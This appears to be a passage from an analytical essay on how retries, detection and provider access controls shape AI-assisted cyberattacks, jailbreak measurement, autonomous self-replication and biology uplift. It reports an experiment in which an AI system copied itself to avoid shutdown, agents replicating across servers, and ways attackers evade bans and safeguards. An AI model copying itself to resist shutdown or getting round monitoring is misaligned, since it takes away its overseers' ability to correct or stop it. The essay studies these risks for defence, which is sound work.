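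The noise made the campaign easy to spot but hard to block. Almost every request came from a different internet address, and the agents used more than 220 addresses against one target. Blocking an address did little to hinder the operator, who would rarely have reused it. McCarthy and Ramati describe one attempt that succeeded, in which the operator moved from stolen credentials for a company's code to full control of a group of its servers.

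Google's analysts say that current tools of this kind "trade stealth for velocity" but that the tools and the models behind them are likely to become stealthier, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026). Failed attacks can also burden defenders more than attackers. After fixes were released for two flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, hundreds of supposed attack programs that didn't work appeared online, and security researchers had to check each one.

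Some attackers don't pay for their own computing. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* describes an ARTEX campaign that Amazon says it disrupted on 5 November. For about a month, the agents stole API keys, the codes that let a program use a paid AI model and charge the use to the key's owner. They then used the keys to pay for further searches, which shifted the expected cost per success to the victims.

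These attackers did lose a great deal when their agents targeted Amazon's decoys, which are systems that look like real services and record everything an intruder does. The agents included their own operating records in requests to the decoys, which showed Amazon how the campaigns worked. An attacker who tries hundreds of targets can still succeed after failing at nearly all of them, but one of those targets may be a decoy that exposes the campaign.

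A decoy also makes the attacker underestimate the risk. Clubic's *Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS* (2026) reports that what was probably an autonomous agent carried out 94 actions on one decoy in 12.7 minutes. It tried five ways to remove data, switching after each failure. Nothing on the decoy stopped it, so its operator could have thought it had gone unnoticed, although AWS had recorded every step.

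### Rebuilding tools and rehearsing in private

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One of them, GTG-20006, was consistent with Russian state espionage and targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Its AI agents checked whether security products detected the group's malware and, if so, changed and rebuilt it until it was no longer detected. The group then prepared the malware for use again.

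When defenders learned to recognise an attacker's tool, someone used to have to put real work into writing a new one. In this case, replacing the tool took only some computing time. Anthropic concludes that capable attackers could, at least in theory, evade new detections faster than defenders can produce them. But a new version of a tool doesn't help an attacker whose stolen account has already been closed.

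Another group, GTG-10007, worked much as the offline scenario assumes. Its Chinese-speaking operators had Claude look for flaws in network and security products, write attack code and test it on copies in their own laboratory. The agents revised the code until it worked. One of these workflows produced more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month. Anthropic doesn't say how many tests failed, and the products' makers could not have seen the failures.

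The operations of GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal, show why it matters whether an attacker can substitute one target for another. After finding a way to steal API keys from one AI company, the actor tried the method, with small changes, on about 30 AI companies in four days. A key from any of them would have been useful. The actor also wanted access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, which had no substitute, and failed to get it after trying more than a dozen methods.

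### What ended each campaign

The table compares the main cases. The column on replacement targets is partly a judgement, since the reports rarely state which other targets the attackers would have accepted.

| Campaign | Who could see the activity | Would another target do? | What it cost the attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Anthropic, and possibly the victims | Partly, since operators chose about 30 | Their Claude accounts, and with them the work on every target |
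| Firewall break-ins | Device owners, if they read their logs | Yes | Little for each failure, but an open server exposed their methods |
| Storm-0940's password guessing | Microsoft and the eight organisations | Probably, for some of its aims | Further guesses at locked accounts |
| Storm-0940's use of stolen credentials | Microsoft, Huntress and ConnectWise | Yes, among ConnectWise's customers | The use of the services ConnectWise suspended |
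| Theft of API keys with ARTEX | Amazon, through its decoys | Yes | Exposure of their methods |
| GTG-50020's search for an unreleased model | Anthropic | No | More than a dozen failed routes |

Amazon's decoys are the only case in which the account clearly links the end of a campaign to an attempt on a particular target. The other attackers could mostly carry on after ordinary failures. They lost more when someone cut off a resource they used against many targets, such as an AI account or a set of stolen credentials.

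### Why these cases don't give a detection chance

These cases are not a fair sample, so they don't show that failures rarely matter. Every publicly reported campaign is one that somebody discovered. *AI Hacking Incidents*, a public database, had collected 289 reported attacks by 17 November 2026, and its compilers warn that their counts show what people noticed and wrote up. Another study by Anthropic draws on 832 accounts that the company banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. All of them were caught, so a detection chance calculated from them would be 100%, whatever the real figure was.

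Investigators are also more likely to discover some kinds of attacker than others. Suppose that 500 campaigns are noisy and 500 are quiet, and that investigators discover and report 40% of the noisy ones and 2% of the quiet ones. Readers would see reports of 200 noisy campaigns and ten quiet ones, and would think that about 95% of campaigns are noisy, when only half are. The other 790 campaigns would go unreported.

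The reports also leave out attackers whom a single failure stopped. If someone tries a stolen password, the company blocks the account and the attacker gives up, there is much less to report than when a campaign survives thousands of failures. Reported cases can therefore make failure look less damaging to attackers than it usually is, even though the reports also miss the quietest attackers.

Each publisher also sees only part of the activity. Anthropic can observe the use of Claude, but the FBI found that Chinese models, mostly DeepSeek's, were the most common on attackers' ARTEX systems. Anthropic also says it chose its 2026 cases because they were notable and new, and that they aren't typical misuse.

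Even the number of successes can be unclear. The FBI wrote that the ConnectWise compromise "enabled access to" more than 2,250 organisations, but IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* (2026) says the figure counts attempted sign-ins. Amazon could not verify what ARTEX agents claimed to have achieved outside its decoys, and GTG-1002's experience gives reason to doubt such claims.

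Estimating the chance of detection requires a count of all attempts, including those nobody noticed. A company can get this count by hiring testers to attack its network without warning its security team. If the testers log 200 separate failed attempts and the team notices 30, the chance of noticing a failure is about 15% for that team and that style of attack. The company would also need to record how often the team then shut the testers out, because a defence can respond to a failure without ending the campaign, as happened with Storm-0940's locked accounts.

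## Who controls the number of retries

When an attacker works on a private copy of a program, the program's maker can't see the failed attempts. But if the attacker's AI model runs on a provider's servers, the provider can read each attempt.

The group GTG-10007 tested attack code in its own laboratory, so the makers of the products it studied saw nothing. Anthropic could see the agents' work, however, and banned the accounts. If the group had run a downloaded model on its own machines, no one else could have seen the work.

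### Five kinds of access

| Access | Cost of one more attempt | Who can see it | What can end the series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model run privately | Computing | Nobody else | The attacker's budget or patience |
| Public service with safeguards | The provider's price | The provider | A refusal, a weaker model or a ban |
| Restricted access for vetted users | The provider's price, and some risk to the user's approval | The provider, which also knows who the user is | Loss of approval |
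| Stolen copy | Computing | Nobody else, once the copy is out | The thief's budget |
| Internal copy | Computing that the developer pays for | The developer, if it monitors its own systems | The developer, by stopping the run |

The developer of an open-weight model may have trained it to refuse harmful requests, but a refusal on a private machine has no consequences for the user. The user can ask again as often as they like, or retrain the model until it stops refusing, and nobody can take the model back.

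A public service charges by the token or by the month. On a monthly plan, another attempt costs nothing extra until the user reaches the limit, so monitoring may limit retries more than price does. Vetted users pay in the same way but have more to lose, because someone who has proved their identity can't easily start again under another name.

Someone who stole a model's parameters could run it as privately as an open-weight model. People and agents inside the company that built the model can already use it, sometimes without the public safeguards, and only the company can catch them. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI took a week to work out that the agents were probably its own.

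Someone who steals an API key gets much less than someone who steals the model. The thief still uses the provider's servers, so the provider sees the requests, but under the key owner's name and on the owner's bill.

### A refused request is evidence

In May 2026, an Anthropic classifier, an automatic filter that labels risky requests, blocked a request for help with a grant application on making a virus more dangerous. Hindustan Times' *Bioweapons research, election meddling and a Yemen-based missile cell* reports that Anthropic traced the request to a reseller that was giving dozens of life scientists access to Claude in a country where Anthropic doesn't offer it. On a private model, the scientist would have seen a refusal, but nobody would have discovered the operation.

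Failures outside the computer can become visible in the same way. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for a rocket. Anthropic says a test firing appears to have failed, and within hours the group asked Claude why.

A single flag is weak evidence, though. Suppose one user in 10,000 is malicious, and a classifier flags 99% of malicious users' requests and 0.1% of everyone else's. Only about one in 11 flagged users is malicious. If the same user triggers a second flag and the flags are independent, the chance rises to about 99%. Retrying after a refusal therefore gives the provider much better evidence than the first request did.

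The flags often aren't independent, since a vaccine researcher may trigger the classifier every working day for good reasons. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that Anthropic banned the users in five biology cases while saying it couldn't assert that they had intended harm. Providers offer vetted access partly because they can't tell legitimate researchers from attackers by counting refusals.

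A provider can also notice an attempt that succeeds, whereas a target sees only what reaches it. The model solved Irregular's encryption task in 1.7% of runs. If the provider notices one run in ten and can then shut the attacker out for good, the campaign formula gives the attacker about a 15% chance of ever succeeding, even counting successes that the provider notices afterwards. If the provider notices one run in 100, the chance is 63%.

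Those figures change if the attacker can come back after a ban. Suppose a new account costs $50 (an invented price). The attacker then goes through about six accounts for each success, and the expected cost per success rises from $224 to about $510, but the attacker will still succeed eventually.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic do about cyber and biology

OpenAI's safeguards for cybersecurity work in layers. Its *Trusted Access for Cyber* describes models trained to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as those for help stealing credentials, and classifiers that monitor traffic for suspicious activity. Its *Cyber Safety* explains that the company reroutes some requests away from GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model released in February 2026. Affected users can regain access by joining the programme for vetted users.

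OpenAI also said it planned to move from checks on accounts to checks on individual requests in most cases. This would be easier on honest users, who would lose one answer instead of access to the model. It would also change what an attacker loses from a failed attempt. A check on the account raises d, because one flagged attempt affects all the later ones. A check on the request mainly lowers p, the chance that an attempt works, and the attacker can keep trying unless someone reviews the flags and bans the account.

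Vetted users get more. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* help page lists three levels:

- The default model is for general work such as reviewing and patching code.
- Verified defenders get more precise safeguards, for tasks such as analysing malware or confirming that a flaw is real.
- GPT-5.5-Cyber allows authorised offensive testing, including writing exploits, with stronger verification and controls on the account.

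OpenAI now calls the programme Daybreak Access and has two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. A vetted account would be worth more to a thief than an ordinary one, which may be why the company tightened its login rules. Mitchell (2026), in *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for cyber access*, reports that individual members had until 1 September to set up a login key stored on a physical device, after which those without one would return to the default model.

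In biology, Anthropic relies more on withholding answers. CBS News reports that newer models such as Claude Fable 5 restrict "a wide range of dual-use biological research queries", meaning questions whose answers could help make a vaccine or a weapon. The Tribune's *Spying, bioweapons, surveillance* lists outright refusals, weaker models and proactive monitoring among the measures Anthropic used in its biology cases. A researcher who gets a weaker model instead of a refusal can keep working, and each further attempt with that model is less likely to help a weapons project.

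Monitoring also needs records. To hide its customers' requests, the reseller in the virus case used a channel that kept no data. In the forum thread *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*, posted by lebovic, a commenter quotes an Anthropic rule that the company will keep all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days, including traffic through other companies' services. These records let an investigator connect requests that look harmless individually. An attacker who spreads the work over several months could still outlast the records, though the commenter points out that Anthropic promises to delete them after 30 days only in "almost all cases".

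### How quickly providers catch abuse

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, or about 63,000 a day. Users appealed 398,000 of the bans and won 42,000 of those appeals. The totals cover every kind of violation, so they don't show how many bans concerned hacking or biology. They also count accounts instead of people, and don't include how many attempts each user made before the ban.

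Neither company's documents give a typical time from the first harmful request to the ban. Individual cases suggest it can take weeks. Anthropic says criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, used one victim's stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, switching between them so the requests blended in with the owners' normal traffic. According to Hindustan Times, a researcher outside the United States planned bird flu experiments with Claude over several weeks and thousands of messages.

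Those were the notable cases, and Anthropic probably stops many cruder attempts sooner. But an attacker who needs 175 runs for a 95% chance of success on a task like Irregular's can do them in parallel, perhaps within a day, so monitoring that takes three weeks doesn't limit that attacker.

Refusals take effect immediately but don't always work. When an Iranian actor building surveillance malware asked for plainly malicious help, Claude refused nine out of ten requests. If that rate applied to repeats of a single request, ten tries would give the actor a 65% chance of at least one answer, but would also produce several refusals that Anthropic could notice. The safeguards were less consistent when the actor split the work into small pieces and spread them over later sessions. An actor doesn't need to retry a refused request if Claude answers harmless-looking parts of it the first time.

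### Coming back after a ban

The reseller in the virus case returned within days under new identities. Within weeks the research was continuing, and Claude was helping to edit write-ups of it. The reseller also routed anything Claude refused to a competitor's model with looser safeguards, so a refusal by one provider barely hindered the reseller's customers. Each provider sees only the attempts sent to its own models.

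Providers can make replacement accounts more expensive. 机器之心's *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology press, reports that around 2 November OpenAI began limiting how many paid accounts could share a device or a payment card. It adds that new usage policies, due on 20 November, would require companies that resell access to get OpenAI's approval. Users were also complaining of a wave of bans, which OpenAI had not confirmed.

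Stricter rules also catch more honest people. The same article describes a security researcher whom OpenAI banned for "Cyber Abuse" after he reverse-engineered software, working out how a program functions from its finished form. OpenAI apologised and restored the account 11 days later. Losing the tool for that long is a real setback for someone defending a system under attack.

Some bans come after the attacker already has what they need. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to help build a surveillance platform that could track about 25 million phone lines. The platform ran on local models, so it kept running after the ban ended Claude's help with the design. Anthropic also has evidence that the Yemeni group had already built a simulation toolkit that works without Claude. An attacker can use a strong hosted model for the hardest part and move the rest to private machines, where no provider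 can cut off retries.

### Success rates that depend on the number of tries

Researchers test safeguards by trying to make a model answer harmful requests, and they usually report an attack success rate. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out that this rate is normally the share of requests that got a harmful answer, not the share of attempts that worked. They also point out that researchers differ in how many attempts they allow for each request.

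They propose that every test should start from a probabilistic threat model, which they write as

M = (s, D, C).

Here s is the exact rule for what counts as a success, D is the distribution of harmful requests that the test is meant to represent, and C is the conditions, including the attacker's resources, information and constraints. A success rate then estimates one specific probability, and two rates are comparable only if the probabilities they estimate are comparable.

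Many published comparisons don't meet this condition. In one study, a method that had 392 tries at each request succeeded on 89% of requests, while a rival that had one try succeeded on 31%. Over 392 tries, even a 1% chance per try gives a 98% chance of at least one success.

Chouldechova and colleagues then tried 160 requests from another study on a small, old open-weight model. They repeated each request 50 times without disguising it, with the model set to give widely varying answers, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. In the original study, the most effective of 17 specialised methods had reached 88% in about 50 tries, and most of the others had stayed below 60%. The two studies used different systems to judge the answers, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but much of the apparent effectiveness of such methods may come from repetition.

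Retries also increase the effect of the judge's mistakes. If an automatic judge marks 1% of harmless answers as harmful, a model that never gives a harmful answer would appear to fail on 39% of requests after 50 tries each.

C should include the terms of access. An attacker can realistically make 392 tries on an open-weight model, because nobody counts them. On a service that bans users after 20 flagged requests, the relevant figure is the success rate within about 20 tries, or within about 20 tries per account if the attacker can obtain several.

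Testing thousands of tries per request is expensive, so *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) estimates the result from far fewer. Putting each request's measured success rate straight into the best-of-k formula underestimates the risk from requests that never succeed in the test. A request with a 0.5% chance of success per try has a 61% chance of failing 100 times in a row. The formula would then predict that it never succeeds, although it almost certainly would in 1,000 tries.

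Feng and colleagues instead assume that the success rates of all the requests follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. They fit the curve to the number of successes on each request in a small test of n tries. The share of requests that succeed at least once in N tries, written ASR@N, is then approximately

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α.

The number α comes from the fitted curve and corresponds to the exponent b in the power law that Schaeffer and colleagues studied. With a larger α, the share of requests that still fail shrinks faster as retries increase. For example, if 60% of requests succeed within 100 tries and α is 0.3, the formula predicts that 80% will succeed within 1,000 tries and 90% within 10,000.

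They tested this on 159 harmful requests, with three attack methods, two models and two automatic judges. From 100 tries per request, they predicted the result of 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the obvious method. The worst of the 12 predictions was off by about six points. Nine of the 12 were too low, usually by very little, but low predictions are the dangerous kind because they understate the risk.

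The formula can also predict how many tries it takes to reach a target success rate. In three cases Feng and colleagues predicted that reaching 95% would take 466, 382 and 197 tries, and the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223. A provider could compare the predicted number with the number of flagged requests it lets through before a ban.

They found that one attack method did better against GPT-4.1-mini on the first try, but another overtook it by the fifteenth. A provider that cuts users off after ten tries should worry more about the first method, while the developer of an open-weight model should worry more about the second.

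The estimates hold only for the requests, models and judges that Feng and colleagues tested, and α could differ for other requests. They also assume that attempts are independent and that the provider doesn't end the series early.

### How long the limits last

Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones, and AISI put the gap on cyber tasks at four to seven months. On those figures, an attacker who can't get past a provider's monitoring today can probably do the same work privately with an open-weight model within a year.

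Waiting also makes each attempt cheaper. If prices fall tenfold in a year, as in Irregular's illustration, its $965 network task would cost about $450 after four months and $250 after seven. An attacker who waits also has no provider watching them.

This supports the view that access limits only delay free retries. The lag is an average over many tasks, and an open-weight model may already be able to do the one task an attacker needs. People who can evade bans don't have to wait at all. The FBI found that attackers using ARTEX mostly chose Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's, which suggests that some have already looked beyond American providers. However, DeepSeek's models can run on a company's servers as well as on private machines.

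Defenders, however, can use the delay to fix bugs. About four months passed between the limited release of Mythos Preview and the announcement of wider access to its successor, and Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in the first month. Anyone who later searches the current version of Firefox with an equally good open-weight model will not find those bugs.

Four months may not be enough to patch most software. Maintainers had fully patched very few of the flaws Mythos Preview found when Anthropic described them in April. Suppose a project has 1,000 serious flaws and can fix 100 a month. It will have fixed 400 if open-weight models catch up in four months, or 700 if they take seven. Its users must then install the fixes.

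However, the delay recurs with each new model. During each delay, attackers who depend on open-weight models search with tools several months older than the defenders'. A maker that checks its code with every new closed model before the open-weight ones catch up can stay ahead of these attackers indefinitely. The advantage disappears if the delay becomes shorter than the time it takes to find a flaw, fix it and distribute the patch.

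Some evidence also suggests that limits on the strongest models hold for a while. Anthropic says that only one of its 2026 misuse cases involved its Fable or Mythos-class models, and in that case someone extracted a model's answers to train another model. The criminal who tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model failed every time. This evidence covers only the attackers Anthropic caught.

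Delay helps much less when defenders have nothing to patch. Guidance software for a rocket doesn't depend on a flaw in someone else's product, so defenders can't make it useless with an update. Keeping the Yemeni group away from strong models for four months would have slowed its work by at most about four months, unless someone used the time to stop the group by other means.

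## Threats where a failure is slow, exposing or final

Access limits work only while the provider can cut off the model. If an AI system copied itself to other people's machines and kept running there, no provider could stop its attempts. Researchers call this autonomous replication and disagree about whether failed attempts would expose the system. The consequences of a failed attempt are also hard to judge when someone uses AI to help make a biological weapon, because each retry can take weeks. They are even harder to judge when an AI system tries to take power from people, because people might have no chance to respond if it succeeded.

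### The stages of replication

To replicate, a system needs a copy of its parameters, a computer to run on, working software on that computer and a way to stay running. AISI's RepliBench (2025) separately tests the abilities needed at each of these stages, with tasks such as passing financial services' identity checks and buying computing power from a cloud company. Who could see a failure depends on the stage.

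| Stage | Who could see a failed try | What a retry needs |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining the parameters | Nobody for an open-weight model, the developer for a closed one | Another download, or another way past the developer's security |
| Obtaining a computer | The cloud company, or the owner of the machine under attack | Another company or another machine |
| Starting a copy on it | The cloud company or the owner | The same machine, if nobody has noticed |
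| Keeping the copy running | The cloud company or the owner, for as long as it runs | Another copy elsewhere |

Only an open-weight model can retry a stage without anyone seeing. It can also practice the third stage on a private machine, because installing software works much the same way everywhere.

According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of RepliBench's 20 evaluations. By summer 2025, two models had passed 60%. They did best at obtaining money and computing power, where a model refused by one company can try many others, and worst at starting a copy and keeping access to the machine, where the owner has the most time to notice. AISI thought the models were unlikely to succeed in the real world, because they would have to complete the whole sequence undetected and the test tasks were simplified.

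RepliBench also reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than 50% chance of at least one success in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 task families. The choice of measure matters here, because a success rate of only 7% per attempt is enough to reach that mark. An attacker who can discard nine failures has the ability being tested, but a system that a cloud company reports after its first failed identity check mostly doesn't.

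### Copying from start to finish

Testing each stage separately can't show how often a system would get through every stage in a row. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) at Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI abilities, tested the full sequence in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. Each agent had to break into a deliberately weak server, copy a model and its software there, and start the copy. A run succeeded if the copy answered requests. The Claude and GPT agents couldn't access their own parameters, so they copied an open-weight Qwen model instead.

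| Model | Runs without a refusal | Runs that produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 37 | 6 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 36 | 29 (81%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 47 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 36 | 12 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B, open-weight | 47 | 9 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B, open-weight | 48 | 16 (33%) |

Much stronger models have come out since, so these rates probably understate what the best models can do on the same servers.

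The percentages leave out refusals, which were common. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of 124 runs, and its rate falls from 19% to 7% if refusals count as failures. Leaving them out makes sense for an open-weight model, because a refusal has no consequences for someone running it privately. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs, and its provider could have seen every refusal.

With Qwen3.5-122B, Air and colleagues then used a copy made by an agent as the next attacker against a different server, and repeated this once.

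| Attack | Runs without a refusal | Full control of the server | Working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 47 | 30 | 9 (19%) |
| First copy | 114 | 107 | 10 (9%) |
| Second copy | 94 | 90 | 6 (6%) |

The copies took control of servers more often than the original had, and the later servers had different weaknesses, so the falling rates don't show that copies are worse attackers. Most failures came after the agent had taken control, when it ran out of room for text in its working memory or a file transfer timed out. Better software could prevent many of these failures.

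These late failures can expose the attack. For each working copy it produced, the second copy also left 14 servers that it controlled but hadn't finished using, which the success rate doesn't count. On a real network, each of those servers could hold a half-finished transfer of a file of about 119 GB, and any owner who looked into it would discover the intrusion.

In a separate test, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself across four rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours 41 minutes, with no human help after the first prompt. If each of the three copying steps had the 33% success rate measured on the first server, all three would succeed about once in 27 tries. The run shows that such a chain is possible, but it is weak evidence of how often one would succeed.

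### One discovered copy, or one surviving copy

One argument holds that spreading can make an AI system easier to destroy, because anyone who finds one copy can work out how to look for the others. The copies share the same parameters and often break into machines the same way, and the copy that is found may also hold the addresses of the machines it attacked. Suppose that each copy has a 1% chance of being discovered per day and that one discovery exposes them all. The system's chance of lasting the day is 90% with ten copies, 37% with 100 and 0.004% with 1,000.

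The opposite argument treats each copy as another attempt, and only one has to survive. Suppose defenders have a 99% chance of finding each of 1,000 copies, independently of the rest. Their chance of finding all of them is again 0.004%. For a 95% chance of finding them all, their chance of missing each copy could be no more than about 1 in 20,000. The all-attempts-succeed measure therefore applies to the defenders, and best-of-k to the system.

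An early experiment illustrates the second argument on a small scale. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), researchers told a system that its user meant to shut it down. The system copied itself before the shutdown, and the copy was still running afterwards.

The two arguments start from the same 1% but make different assumptions about whether discoveries are independent. Air and colleagues offer evidence for both. The agents used different folders, scripts and ways of moving the files for each copy, so a search for one set-up would miss many copies. But every copy produces large transfers, heavy use of graphics processors and network scanning, which a defender could look for everywhere. Companies that do ordinary AI work produce the same signs, which slows the search.

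The success rate a self-replicating system needs also depends on how quickly defenders remove its copies. Each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, and Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intruder. A copy that makes one attempt an hour for ten days before defenders remove it makes 240 attempts, so the number of copies grows if more than one attempt in 240 (about 0.4%) succeeds. If defenders remove each copy after a day, more than one attempt in 24 (about 4%) must succeed.

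The rates in the experiment were far above both figures, but the agents had an easy task. Air and colleagues gave them the address of a server with a simple flaw, the right hardware and no defences. They didn't test whether agents could find such servers on the internet, which they think is probably the main obstacle to replication. If only one in 100 servers that a copy tries is suitable, the 19% rate drops to 0.19%, and the population dies out even with ten days per copy. An open-weight model as good as Opus 4.6 would manage 0.81%, and its copies would multiply.

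Palisade also built a simulator that chains together the measured times and rates and assumes an unlimited supply of weak targets. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that one simulated run produced 13,000 copies in 12 hours, so the number doubled about every 53 minutes. The researchers call this an upper limit.

Outside experts mostly question whether the test targets were realistic. In Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, the security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly compares the test environments to "soft jelly" and expects a far less frightening result on a company network with even a medium level of monitoring. Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade replies, in effect, that this protection won't last, because a system that can copy itself to thousands of computers would soon be impossible to shut down.

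His reply is strongest for models that fit on ordinary hardware. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, argues that a dangerous model would very likely be small enough to run on an unmonitored computer cluster. If only a few people had the model, authorities might stop it from spreading, but they could hardly verify that no other copies existed. The paper also notes that some self-copying systems might spread widely without being able to do much harm.

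Few published tests measure how well copies survive when someone is trying to remove them. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes one, in which an automated process regularly shuts down some of the services an agent has set up. Adding a defender who searches for the remaining copies after finding the first would test the disputed assumption directly.

Developers have lowered the priority of replication in their own rules. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic's 2026 safety policy no longer lists replication among the abilities that trigger its third level of safeguards. OpenAI moved replication to a research category, so it no longer holds up releases.

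### Laboratory work, where a retry takes days

Replication attempts can run in parallel and take an hour each. Laboratory work is much slower. A failed step uses up materials and may waste weeks, and the person often learns only that the final result is wrong, which any of several earlier mistakes could have caused.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how much language models help beginners with such work. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the best models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with the safety filters off. Over eight weeks, the participants used harmless materials to work through five tasks that stand in for the stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence, and they could attempt each task as often as they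 liked.

The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks, which 4 of 77 people (5.2%) achieved in the group with models, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet-only group. The table gives success rates for each task, derived from the risk ratios and risk differences that Hong and colleagues report.

| Task | Succeeded, internet only | Succeeded, with models | Median attempts to succeed (internet only / with models) |
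|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes | 78% | 82% | 8 / 5 |
| Growing cells (core) | 55% | 69% | 4 / 3 |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% | 2 / 2 |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% | 2 / 2 |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 2 / 2 |

Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that models make success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be anything from a moderate reduction to more than a doubling. The trial's planners had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to complete the core tasks, but successes were rarer, which left the trial too small. At the observed rates, it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

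Even so, the result is the best available evidence on beginners, and it doesn't fit the view that models had already made this work easy. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks, so it was easier than a real project. But the models date from mid-2025, and newer ones may help more.

### Why written tests say little about the laboratory

Written tests had suggested a much larger effect. In an experiment that AISI describes, people without a scientific background who used a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing feasible instructions for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet (interval 2.8 to 7.9). CSIS points out that the result concerns writing instructions, not producing anything.

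Best-of-k scoring widens the gap between a model's score and a beginner's chance of success. Suppose a model writes workable instructions 30% of the time. Its best-of-ten score is 97%, because an expert marks all ten answers and can identify any that work. A beginner can't tell which ones work without trying them in the laboratory. If there is time to try only two, the chance that at least one is workable is 51%. If the beginner also carries out workable instructions correctly only one time in five, the chance of success falls to about 12%.

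In the trial, the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task. Participants with models sent in their first request for materials sooner than those without, but both groups asked for the correct materials at similar rates.

The number of attempts someone can make depends on their laboratory as well as on biology. CSIS describes research in which experts used specialised models to design thousands of genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. Of the nearly 300 they made and tested, 16 worked. This 5% success rate was enough because the experts could test hundreds of designs and recognise the ones that worked. At the same rate, a beginner with time for two designs would have about a 10% chance of finding one that worked. A best-of-300 score is therefore fairly realistic for a well-equipped laboratory but almost meaningless for a person working alone.

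Failures can also expose someone who is trying to make a weapon. After each one, they may have to reorder from suppliers, some of whom check what customers order. CSIS reports that the US framework for screening synthetic DNA orders dates from 2023 and that an update due in 2025 remains unfinished. Better screening would make a repeated order more likely to lead to an investigation.

### Help with finding out what went wrong

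When attempts are few and slow, the most valuable help may be an explanation of the last failure. Suppose a beginner has time for three attempts, each with a 10% chance of success, or 27% overall. A model that doubles the chance on every attempt raises the overall chance to 49%. A second model doesn't improve the first attempt, but it explains each failure well enough to raise the chance to 30% on the second attempt and 50% on the third. This raises the overall chance to 69%, but a test of first attempts alone would show no benefit from the second model.

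Models already do well on written questions about failed experiments. AISI found that the best ones scored almost 90% higher than human experts, whose average was 44%. In mid-2025, models also began to beat experts on questions that include photographs, such as images of a contaminated dish.

The trial is only weak evidence that this helps beginners. Participants with models needed fewer attempts at growing cells and succeeded about six days earlier. They also got further through almost every step of the other tasks, even where they didn't finish. But 40% of them never uploaded an image, so many may never have shown the model what had gone wrong. AISI says that in its own studies people who used the model more were more likely to succeed, whereas Hong and colleagues found no clear link between use and success in growing cells. The findings could differ because the tasks were different, or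 because people who are doing well ask more questions.

To measure this kind of help, an evaluator would record what participants did after each failure, including whether they found the true cause and how much better the next attempt went. Hong and colleagues tracked progress through 22 steps, which revealed more than the final success rates did, but they counted attempts without comparing one with the next.

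### The first critical try

In a biology laboratory, most failures set back the attacker. If an AI system tried to take power from people, the people would be the ones who couldn't recover from failing. In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that at some level of ability, an AI system could defeat humanity if it tried. If its goals conflict with human survival at that point, he argues, everyone dies, and nobody can study the mistake and build a better system. He concludes that people must succeed on what he calls the first critical try.

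Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that industries such as aviation improved by learning from accidents. Irreversible or global harms would remove that source of learning. They assessed the safety policies of 12 AI companies and found measures against loss of control to be vastly underdeveloped. Most of the companies described research plans instead.

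One reply is that developers get many tries that aren't critical, because they can test weaker systems, catch them misbehaving and correct the method before building stronger ones. Yudkowsky doubts that the lessons will carry over, because a system that can't take over has reason to behave well until it can. On his view, even if a system with no chance of taking over behaved well in 10,000 tests, that would show little about what it would do with a good chance.

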